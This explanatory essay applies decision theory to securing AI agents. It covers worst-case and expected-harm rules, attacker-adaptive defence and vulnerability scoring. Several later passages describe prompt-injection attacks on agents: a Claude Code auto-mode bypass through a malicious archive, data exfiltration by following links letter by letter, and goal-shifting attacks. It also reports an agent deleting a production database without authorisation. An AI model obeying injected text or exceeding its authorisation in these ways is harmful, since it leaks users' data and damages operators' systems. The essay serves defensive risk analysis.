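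Breaking the sure-thing principle can also lead people to abandon their own plans. Suppose someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" will learn whether the ball is yellow before making a final choice. If it isn't yellow, the choice is between red and black. The chance of red is now between one in three and certainty, and the chance of black is between zero and two in three. A person who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will switch to red. Knowing this in advance, the person might pay not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

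Hill describes such sequences of choices as the main point of dispute between supporters of expected utility and their critics. Some critics accept that the problem is real but think a rule that takes the quality of the evidence into account is worth adopting despite it. An operator who reassesses the risk with each new model will face such sequences more often than one who chooses a safeguard once.

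Another approach is to keep the sure-thing principle and accept that some options can't be ranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every plausible probability, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across those probabilities is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. By the objective standard, the company has no grounds for preferring either A or C to the other. This accurately reflects what its engineers know, but the company still has to decide how to spend the $30,000.

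### Harsanyi's objection to worst-case reasoning

The philosopher Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* to argue that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objected that the rule leads to absurd choices, such as never crossing a street. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly there, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than the worst outcome of staying, which is a poor job, so maximin requires you to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

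Harsanyi traced the problem to maximin's lack of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the possibility of a crash should have less and less influence on the decision, but under maximin it has the same influence until the chance reaches zero, and then none.

The objection is decisive against Wald's rule when people have good evidence that the disaster is very unlikely, as they do for plane crashes. It is weaker against maxmin expected utility, because a decision maker can restrict the set of probabilities that the rule considers. If the company could show that the chance of losing its database was at most one in a million, the highest expected cost would be about $140,000 with A and $190,000 with C, so the company would buy A.

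Narrowing the range can change the answer. If the company keeps 0.01% as the lower limit, A becomes the better choice under maxmin expected utility once the upper limit falls below 0.125%, and under minimax regret once it falls below 0.24%. With an upper limit of 0.2%, for example, A's highest expected cost is $220,000, still above C's $190,000, but A's maximum regret is $30,000, less than C's $46,000. The two rules agree on the original example only because its range is wide. A test that lowered the upper limit from 1% to 0.3% would not change either answer.

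Restricting the set raises the problem of who decides which probabilities are plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a proposal to rate each probability by how well the evidence supports it and drop those below a chosen threshold. Choosing the threshold requires a judgment about how cautious to be. Hill points out that under maxmin expected utility, a wider set can mean either that a person knows less or that they dislike uncertainty more, and the set doesn't show which. At the support company, engineers might widen their range to be safe, and managers might then apply a cautious rule without realizing that the engineers had already allowed for caution. It would help to ask the engineers for a range that reflects only the evidence and leave the caution to the managers.

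*Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) proposes giving each probability a weight and multiplying the regrets by it, instead of dropping some probabilities entirely. The influence of an implausible figure then shrinks gradually, as Harsanyi thought it should. If the company considered only the two ends of its range and gave full weight to 0.01%, it would switch to A once the weight on 1% fell below about 0.13.

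Rawls defended maximin differently, arguing that it is reasonable only in certain situations, which writers on precaution have since tried to specify. Harsanyi conceded that maximin is sometimes reasonable, but argued that this is only when it does about as well as expected utility. Where the two give very different results, he thought expected utility was always the sensible one.

For C, the two are close over much of the range. If the chance of losing the database is 0.1%, choosing C over A costs the company an extra $10,000 on a total of $190,000. At the bottom of the range it costs an extra $46,000, which is harder to dismiss. But to apply Harsanyi's test, the company must compare the results by expected utility, which requires the probability it doesn't have. His examples are convincing largely because everyone already knows that most planes land safely.

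### What goes on the list

All these rules require the company to list the possible states and the options. As *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts it, decision theory deals with "known unknowns", not "unknown unknowns".

Wald's rule is especially sensitive to the list of states. Suppose the support company realizes that its agent could damage other companies' systems and leave the company liable for $100 million. Neither A nor C affects that risk. Assume that at most one disaster happens in a year. The worst outcome with either safeguard is now the $100 million liability, plus that year's refunds and the price of the safeguard. A saves $50,000 in refunds, so its worst total is $50,000 lower, and the rule now favours A. The company would leave its database exposed to a $40 million loss because of a larger harm that neither safeguard can prevent.

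Adding the $100 million liability doesn't change the minimax regret choice. In the new state the regret from C is $50,000, less than the $39.95 million regret from A if the agent destroys the database. The expected utility choice doesn't change either, because the liability adds the same amount to the expected cost of both options.

Milnor (1951) studied the axioms behind rules like these in *Games Against Nature*. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found that the axioms usually given for maximin don't always require it. If every outcome in the bad states is worse than every outcome in the good ones, a rule that ignores the bad states and applies maximin to the rest satisfies the same axioms. The $100 million liability is such a case, because a year with it would be worse than any year without it, whether the company chose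 A or C. Ignoring the liability would bring the company back to C. That would be a mistake if the company were also considering a safeguard that reduced the liability, but then the bad outcomes would no longer all be worse than the good ones.

To account for harms the company hasn't thought of, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a "residual state" that stands for everything missing from the list, with a weight for how much it should count. The company doesn't need to know what the missing harms are, but it has to set an upper limit on how much better one option could do than the other if they happened. With the maximum regrets above, the company would still choose C unless A's possible advantage in the residual state, multiplied by the weight, reached $350,000. Setting such a limit is harder when an agent's worst case has no obvious bound.

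Minimax regret also has a weakness, because adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes spending the $30,000 on connecting the agent to more of the company's systems. The agent's extra work would net the company $400,000 if the risk is at the bottom of the range, but the extra damage would result in a net loss of $500,000 if the risk is at the top.

| Option | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 1% | Maximum regret |
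|---|---|---|---|
| A | $380,000 | $350,000 | $380,000 |
| C | $426,000 | $0 | $426,000 |
| Connect more systems | $0 | $870,000 | $870,000 |

The company rejects the proposal but, after considering it, now prefers A to C, even though nothing about A, C or the agent has changed. At the low probability, both safeguards now look poor compared with the $400,000, and C looks slightly worse than A.

This breaks a principle named after the statistician Chernoff, which appears as an exercise in the University of Washington's *Decisions Under Ignorance*. Under that principle, an option that is acceptable on a long list should still be acceptable on a shorter list that includes it. Here, A is the choice from three options but not from A and C alone. Maxmin expected utility doesn't have this problem, because each option's score doesn't depend on the other options. It would select C with or without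 the proposal.

The weakness matters in practice because a manager who wanted A could get it by adding a reckless project to the list. But Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret keeps its ranking when the new option is not the only best one in any state. For example, adding the leak safeguard (B), which nets nothing at either end of the range, would leave C ahead. Before it calculates the regrets, the company can protect itself by removing any option it would never approve.

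## Does likelihood still guide defence when an attacker chooses the target?

The support company has so far assumed that guarding against one risk doesn't change the probability of the others. That is reasonable for accidents, since a filter on outgoing messages doesn't make an agent that misreads a ticket any more likely to destroy the database. But an attacker blocked by the filter may give up on stealing data and try to destroy the database instead, so the probability of each attack depends partly on the defences.

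Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared protecting several sites against chance with protecting them against an adversary, on a limited budget. In their model, each extra dollar spent at a site does as much good as the last. The best plan against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while the best plan against an adversary spreads it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Dividing the budget proportionally, a common practice, is not the best plan in either case.

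### A calculation with two targets

Suppose a manufacturer expects one attack on either of two systems. Sabotage of its factory controls would cost $10 million, and theft of its customer database would cost $4 million. The manufacturer has two units of defence to divide between the systems. If it assigns x units to a system, an attack there succeeds with probability e⁻ˣ. An attack on an undefended system always succeeds, while one unit of defence cuts the chance to 37% and two units cut it to 14%.

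An attacker who can see the defences and wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the system with the larger expected loss. The manufacturer therefore does best by making the two losses equal, because if one were larger, it could gain by moving some defence there from the other:

10 × e⁻ˣ¹ = 4 × e⁻ˣ², with x₁ + x₂ = 2

This minimax solution puts 1.46 units on the factory and 0.54 on the database, and the expected loss is $2.33 million wherever the attacker strikes.

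Now suppose the odds are fixed at 10% for the factory and 90% for the database, perhaps because the attacks come from automated programs that can't change targets. The expected loss is

0.1 × 10 × e⁻ˣ¹ + 0.9 × 4 × e⁻ˣ²

It is lowest with 0.36 units on the factory and 1.64 on the database.

| Defence of factory and database | Expected loss if the odds are fixed | Expected loss if the attacker chooses |
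|---|---|---|
| 1.46 and 0.54 (minimax) | $2.33 million | $2.33 million |
| 0.36 and 1.64 (best for fixed odds) | $1.40 million | $6.98 million |

If the manufacturer uses minimax and the odds turn out to be fixed, it loses an extra $0.93 million on average. If it relies on the odds and the attacker turns out to be free to choose, it loses an extra $4.65 million. Minimax is therefore the better of the two if the chance of a free attacker is more than one in six. At one in six, a compromise of 0.91 and 1.09 units would beat both, with an expected loss of $2.01 million. If the chance is above 44%, no split does better than minimax.

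Minimax here ignores the odds that the attacker will strike a given target, but it still uses the odds that the defence will hold. A strict worst-case rule would ignore both, so it would give no basis for choosing between the splits, because a $10 million loss is possible under either.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, made the same comparison for 47 US urban areas, using estimates of property losses from terrorism and a federal budget of $675 million. In one case, a random attacker was equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. The best plan against that attacker spent the whole budget on those two cities, with an expected loss of $7.5 million, but left San Francisco open to a $57 million loss. The best plan against a strategic attacker covered six cities and limited the expected loss to $20.9 million. This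 second plan was better unless the attacker was more than 73% likely to be random.

That threshold was even higher in Shan and Zhuang's other main cases, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme ones. Their model also assumes that the attacker values every target as the government does, which favours minimax because it rules out attackers who prefer a target that matters less to the government.

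### Why records of past attacks can mislead

US agencies have often ranked terrorism risks with the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. The product is expected harm, with likelihood split into threat and vulnerability. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula leaves out correlations among the three factors and doesn't show how to divide a budget. He also argued that a direct estimate of what an intelligent opponent will do can be ambiguous or wrong, because the opponent adapts. He recommended that defenders work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis, as the manufacturer did with minimax.

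*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses a hypothetical set of records to show how badly a defender can go wrong.

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

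Both groups succeed about twice as often with method 2. Method 1 has the better overall record only because skilled attackers happened to use it. A defender who sees only the totals will conclude that method 1 is four times as likely to succeed and will defend against it. If the new defences push everyone towards method 2, each group's success rate will roughly double.

Attackers can also research whether a plan will work before they use it. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, one plan of attack has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%. A defender who expects the attacker to use the better plan would put all the defences there. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether that plan will work has a 40% chance of learning that it won't and switching to the other. Defending only against the better plan would then save 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defences would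 save 576,000. If the attacker could learn little from research, concentrating the defences would be the right choice.

Attackers can do this kind of research on AI agents with little effort. Many companies build agents on the same few commercial models, so an attacker can often test prompt injections on a private copy of a similar agent before sending one to the target.

### When protecting one target endangers another

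In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) studied a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants and an attacker who can see the defences. Protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so a target can be too secure. The defender might even do better to waste money than to spend it on a minor target that is already safe, because the extra protection would send attackers towards something more valuable.

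The support company's safeguard against leaks (B) could have this effect. It lowers the annual chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, which saves $30,000. Suppose attackers cause all the leaks, and a tenth of the attackers B stops destroy the database instead. The chance of losing the database would double from 0.1% to 0.2%, adding $40,000 of expected harm, so B would do more harm than good even if it were free.

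Removing the agent's permission to delete data (C) carries much less of this danger. Even if every destruction of the database were deliberate and every attacker stopped by C stole data instead, the extra leaks would cost $3,000 a year, while C saves $40,000. And once C is in place, attackers stopped by B can't destroy the database instead. So a company that ranks strictly by expected harm has a reason to deal with its most severe harm first if it thinks attackers would switch.

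Some measures leave attackers no other target to switch to. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analysed border defence and intelligence work, which protect every site at once if they succeed. The closest equivalent for an agent is to keep strangers' text away from it, but a support agent has to read their messages. Powell also considered threats that are only partly deliberate, such as a disease that terrorists might spread but that could also break out naturally. The loss of a database is a threat of this kind because either a hijacked agent or an agent's own mistake could cause it, and C works equally well in both cases.

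*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, a game-theory analysis of both threats, finds that when more defensive investment doesn't deter an attacker altogether, it can lead the attacker either to put in less effort or to try harder to make up for the lower chance of doing damage.

### The habit of assuming the worst

Computer security has long put more effort into limiting damage than into predicting attacks. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access its job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even where nobody is attacking. Many security teams now also design systems assuming that an attacker has already broken into part of them. They work out what the intruder could reach next and put barriers in the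 way, without estimating the odds of the break-in.

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Schneier (2010) criticized a crude form of worst-case reasoning, in which people imagine the worst possible outcome and act as if it were certain. He was writing mainly about terrorism, where attackers choose their targets. He objected that people who reason this way focus on extreme risks and neglect other costs and benefits. They demand proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can give. He also argued that such reasoning can support either side of an argument, since a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a society without enough power might collapse. And it rewards ignorance, he wrote, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

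These are good objections to banning an activity because of what might go wrong. A manager could argue against using the support agent because it might destroy the database, or for using it because customers reporting fraud might otherwise wait too long for an answer. The objections are weaker against the manufacturer's use of minimax, because its budget limits the cost and its calculation includes the chance that each defence holds. They are weaker still against withholding access that an agent doesn't need, which has little downside even if nobody attacks.

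Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argued that people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent is searching for a weak point. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, that isn't reassuring, because the opponent is looking for those actions. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to show that there is no such opponent, or that the disastrous actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

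A different reason to plan for the worst case is that most possible outcomes are bad, even though nobody is selecting them. The argument should then be about how common the bad outcomes are. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, though they usually don't believe it, because a method that keeps messages secret under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Shlegeris adds that effort sometimes does the most good in situations that are worse than expected, and that many unlikely failures can add up.

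For the support agent, "it's very unlikely" is a good answer to worries about accidents but a poor one to worries about attacks. If good evidence showed that the agent would delete the database by mistake only once in a million years, the company could reasonably spend its money elsewhere. But if one strangely worded message in a million would make the agent leak customer data, an attacker may find that message and send it.

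### Limits that don't depend on the odds

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may never go away. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by marking form input as data, so the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it has received, including both the operator's instructions and a stranger's email.

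In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its special access. Engineers can usually fix such a program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the risk can be reduced but not removed. The impact of a prompt injection is then the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. He recommends fixed limits that don't rely on the model's judgment, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too high. He still takes likelihood into account, since he also recommends techniques that make injections harder and monitoring that could catch an attacker's early, failed attempts.

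One way to set fixed limits is to control which abilities an agent can combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving the same agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, a stranger can write to it and get it to send back private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, however persuasive the stranger's message is.

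Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to harmful actions as well as theft. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check.

The support agent has all three, because it reads customers' messages, opens their accounts, and issues refunds and changes the database. Removing its ability to issue refunds and change the database wouldn't bring it within the rule, because it could still leak data in a reply. The company could have a person approve refunds, database changes and replies that contain account details. It could also let the agent open only the account of the logged-in customer who is writing. This limit on account access follows a principle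 that David C credits to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

Neither Willison's rule nor Meta's requires an estimate of how often injections succeed. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security, and he has since said the same of 99%. If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 kinds of attack, an attacker who finds the remaining one can use it every time.

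A test of Claude Code in 2026 gives some support to this view. In its "auto mode", an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most new sessions would use it from 14 August. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, had run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that succeeded. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) describes how it tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running code that quietly loaded a malicious file from it.

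Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that versions of the attack worked in three, three and four out of five runs. Rehberger cautioned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. But they do show that an attacker who looks for an attack outside a fixed list can succeed often, even when every attack on the list fails.

Human approval can fail too. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers that secretly replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People might be more careful with their own company's systems, but an operator who meets the Rule of Two by adding an approval button may get much less protection than the rule implies.

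Fixed limits can also have loopholes. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could open, to stop attackers from getting it to leak private data by visiting an address that contained the data. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since closed the loophole.

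The Rule of Two also permits some dangerous agents. Willison, commenting on *New prompt injection papers*, pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS could satisfy the rule by reading only the company's own files and still delete the production database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. The agent at PocketOS had a valid token, but nobody had authorized it to delete the database.

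### What attackers want

Attackers have constraints and preferences, so they often don't choose the target whose loss would hurt the defender most. Bier notes that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, however devastating an attack might be, because attackers may lack access to the virus or fear an epidemic in their own communities.

The manufacturer's likely attackers may be thieves, who can sell customer data but would earn nothing by damaging a factory. If the manufacturer were certain of this, it could put both units of defence on the database and reduce its expected loss to $0.54 million, less than a quarter of the minimax figure. If a saboteur came instead, the manufacturer would lose the full $10 million. Protecting only the database gives a lower expected loss than minimax if the chance of a saboteur is below about 19%.

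Information about attackers also helps decide who needs the strictest limits. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a "Lockdown Mode" for ChatGPT, which restricts the outgoing connections that an injection could use to steal data. Willison praised it because it doesn't rely on an AI model to recognize attacks. But OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone, since it makes ChatGPT less useful. He recommended it for people who face a higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. The safeguard works without an estimate of how likely an attack is, but people need at least a rough one to decide whether to turn it on.

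FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) estimates such risks in dollars. It multiplies how often a loss occurs by how much it costs, and calculates the frequency from how often someone tries and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies the method to AI agents but uses the Rule of Two as a first filter. If an agent has all three properties and no human check, the analyst assumes that a targeted injection is almost certain to succeed. The analyst still has to estimate how often attackers will try and how much damage they could do.

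This division is sensible because a company can learn something about the number of attempts from its own logs and from similar companies, while the success rate may jump as soon as someone finds a new attack. The results still depend on accurate inputs. The FAIR Institute's main example is an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them about what it finds. The institute assumes that 0.5% of the checks lead to a damaging email and counts 2.5 such emails a week, for an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million. But 0.5% of 500 checks a day is 2.5 emails a day, so the loss should be several times larger. The recommended safeguards cost $80,000 and would be worth buying either way, but a similar error could reverse the ranking if the cost of the safeguards were closer to the loss they would prevent.

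Even a well-measured frequency can become useless once attackers take an interest. The support company's most reliable number, its 2,000 wrong refunds a year, counts only accidents. If a customer discovered a message that always produced a $50 refund and posted it online, 20,000 people could take $1 million before anyone noticed. Halving accidental refunds (A) might do nothing to prevent that. A daily limit on total refunds would cap the loss however likely the discovery is, and the company could use its past records to set the limit high enough for ordinary business.

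## Which ranking has worked better for software vulnerabilities?

Companies that patch software also face attackers who choose their targets, but they have years of records of what those attackers did. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. Because security teams can't fix every vulnerability at once, they have to rank them, and researchers have compared ranking by severity with ranking by likelihood of exploitation.

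### Scores, lists and decision trees

The most widely used ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much an attacker could then read, alter or shut down. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or more are Critical. Patching the highest-scoring flaws first is close to ranking by worst-case harm, but not the same, because the score also depends on ease of attack.

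The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. It updates its scores daily, using information such as the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether anyone has published code for an attack. EPSS doesn't estimate damage, so it covers only the likelihood part of expected harm.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA also has its own version of a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). As Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe it, an analyst answers four questions:

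- Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Could the attacker automate the attack?
- How much would it harm the organization's mission and the public?

The answers lead to one of four instructions, from "Track" (patch on the normal schedule) to "Act" (patch as soon as possible). SSVC uses both likelihood and severity but does not multiply them.

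### What the early studies found

In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), a preliminary version of their 2014 study, Allodi and Massacci tested whether a high CVSS score predicted exploitation. They borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers can study whether smoking causes lung cancer by comparing patients who have the disease with similar patients who don't. Allodi and Massacci compared flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit with flaws from a national database, a public collection of attack code, and kits sold on black markets. They drew 400 repeated samples and took into account differences in the type of damage, the software and the year. Jacobs and colleagues cite the 2014 study among several showing that CVSS predicts exploitation poorly.

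Later studies measured coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a team patched, and efficiency, the share of patched flaws that attackers exploited. If attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws and a team patches 100, including 20 of those 50, its coverage is 40% and its efficiency is 20%. Patching all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but lower efficiency to 5%.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced EPSS, reported that patching every flaw with a CVSS severity score of at least 8 gave 48.9% coverage (the share of exploited flaws that were patched) and 8.2% efficiency (the share of patched flaws that were exploited). Patching only flaws with a score of 10 cut coverage to 14.9% and raised efficiency only to 9.5%. Attackers had exploited 4.2% of the flaws in the sample, so choosing flaws by severity was about twice as efficient as choosing at random, but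 limiting patches to those with the highest score improved efficiency only slightly.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the third version of EPSS on exploitation attempts in December 2022.

| Policy | Share of all flaws patched | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Highest EPSS scores, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
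| Any flaw that lets an attacker run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| KEV list only | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A team could also reach about 82% coverage by patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher, but it would have to fix 110,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 14,000 using EPSS. In 2025, Empirical Security, the company behind EPSS, reported a similar reduction in *Introducing EPSS v4*, where matching the CVSS policy's coverage required patching 6% of all flaws instead of 50.7%.

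The differences are large, but EPSS's developers ran the tests and measured the outcome it was built to predict. An attempted attack counted even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw. The records came mainly from sensors that recognize known attacks on internet-facing systems, so they could miss new or carefully targeted attacks, which may be the most damaging kind.

### Tests by other researchers

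Koscinski and colleagues compared how CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a machine-learning index of exploitability rated 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems. Thirteen of the 600 were on the KEV list. Twelve of those had CVSS scores of 7 or higher, while nine had EPSS scores below 0.1 and three had no EPSS score yet. Koscinski and colleagues also found that fewer than 20% of the 1,226 flaws then on the KEV list had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before CISA listed them.

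This is a fair warning against treating a low EPSS score as a sign of safety, but it's a poor test of EPSS as a ranking, because a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation may still be more urgent than almost every other flaw. High CVSS scores were little help in setting priorities, since more than half of the 600 flaws had them.

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication. It then selected the top 5% of flaws by each score and counted how many joined the KEV list in the next 180 days.

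| Flaws published | Later joined KEV | In EPSS selection | In CVSS selection | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% would have included about two of the 40. In 2025, EPSS did much better than that and CVSS somewhat better. But most of the CVSS selection was arbitrary, because thousands of flaws tied at 9.8 and Martinuz and Ceravolo used publication date to choose 1,678 of the 1,919 from among them. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9, still well below EPSS. For early 2026, different choices would have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5, so neither ranking was clearly better.

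Both missed more than half of the flaws that later joined the KEV list. But the list is a narrow measure, with 1,226 entries in the earlier study, while Empirical Security records exploitation attempts against about 12,000 flaws every month. EPSS looks excellent when judged against all exploitation attempts, but much weaker when judged against KEV listings alone.

### Has AI made past attacks a poorer guide?

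AI tools are helping people find flaws faster. SecurityBrief reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, disclosed 164% more flaws in the first quarter of 2026. The security association FIRST attributed the increase to AI-assisted tools. The national database added more than 15,000 flaws that quarter, compared with about 25,000 in all of 2022.

longform.social quotes Anthropic's advice for dealing with the surge, which is to patch the KEV list first and then everything above a chosen EPSS score. Security leaders disagree about this. Some argue that EPSS relies on data that arrives too late, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*.

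The available results don't show that past attacks have stopped being useful for prediction. Empirical Security says the third version of EPSS became only slightly less accurate over two years. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version and about 0.025 for random guessing. EPSS lost its lead in Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures for early 2026, but those figures cover only 11 listings, so a difference of one means little.

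Delay is a more serious problem. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that were on the KEV list by day 30. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws were listed by then and 40 were added later. A team that waited a month for better information would have been too late to act before most of the listings, whichever score it used.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to patch high-risk flaws quickly and defer others, warning that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack. Agencies must set priorities by asking whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, whether an attacker can automate the attack and how much control the attacker would gain. They can answer all four questions without estimating a probability.

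### How coarse scales reverse the order

Where there is little data, many organizations use a risk matrix, which can rank risks in the wrong order, as it did for the support agent's harms. In 2008, Cox showed that this can happen even if every risk is in the correct box.

Suppose the support company calls a likelihood of 1% to 10% a year medium and anything above that high. It calls a cost of $100,000 to $1 million medium. It then compares two risks:

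| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent corrupts a month of orders | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Medium likelihood, medium severity |
| Agent offers unauthorized discounts | 11% | $110,000 | $12,100 | High likelihood, medium severity |

The matrix ranks the discounts first, although the corrupted orders have almost seven times the expected harm and would cost more than eight times as much if they happened. It therefore contradicts both the expected-harm ranking and the worst-case ranking. This happens because the matrix puts the probabilities of the two risks, 11% for the discounts and 9% for the corrupted orders, in different boxes, but puts their losses, $110,000 and $900,000, in the same box.

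Risks in the same box can also differ greatly in expected harm. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1 million would both be medium on each scale, but the expected harm is $1,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second. Using more boxes reduces these errors, but so many flaws score 9.8 that even a scale with 101 possible scores can leave most of the choice about what to fix first undecided.

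### A severity score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS to AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current draft in March 2026. The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

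AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to self-modify. Each gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent and 0.67 if they are strong.

Likelihood affects the score mainly through the threat multiplier. The multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, because attackers can often write an injection in ordinary language and use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

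In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 5.0 and the final score is 7.1. With no reported exploit, the final score would be 4.7. In another example, an attacker gets an agent to infect a company's internal systems. This has a CVSS score of 9.4 and a final score of 9.9, which would fall only to 9.7 with no reported exploit. Likelihood therefore has the least influence on the scores of the most severe flaws. The multiplier doesn't measure how often attacks occur either, so an attack that has hit one company gets the same 1.00 as one that hits thousands every day.

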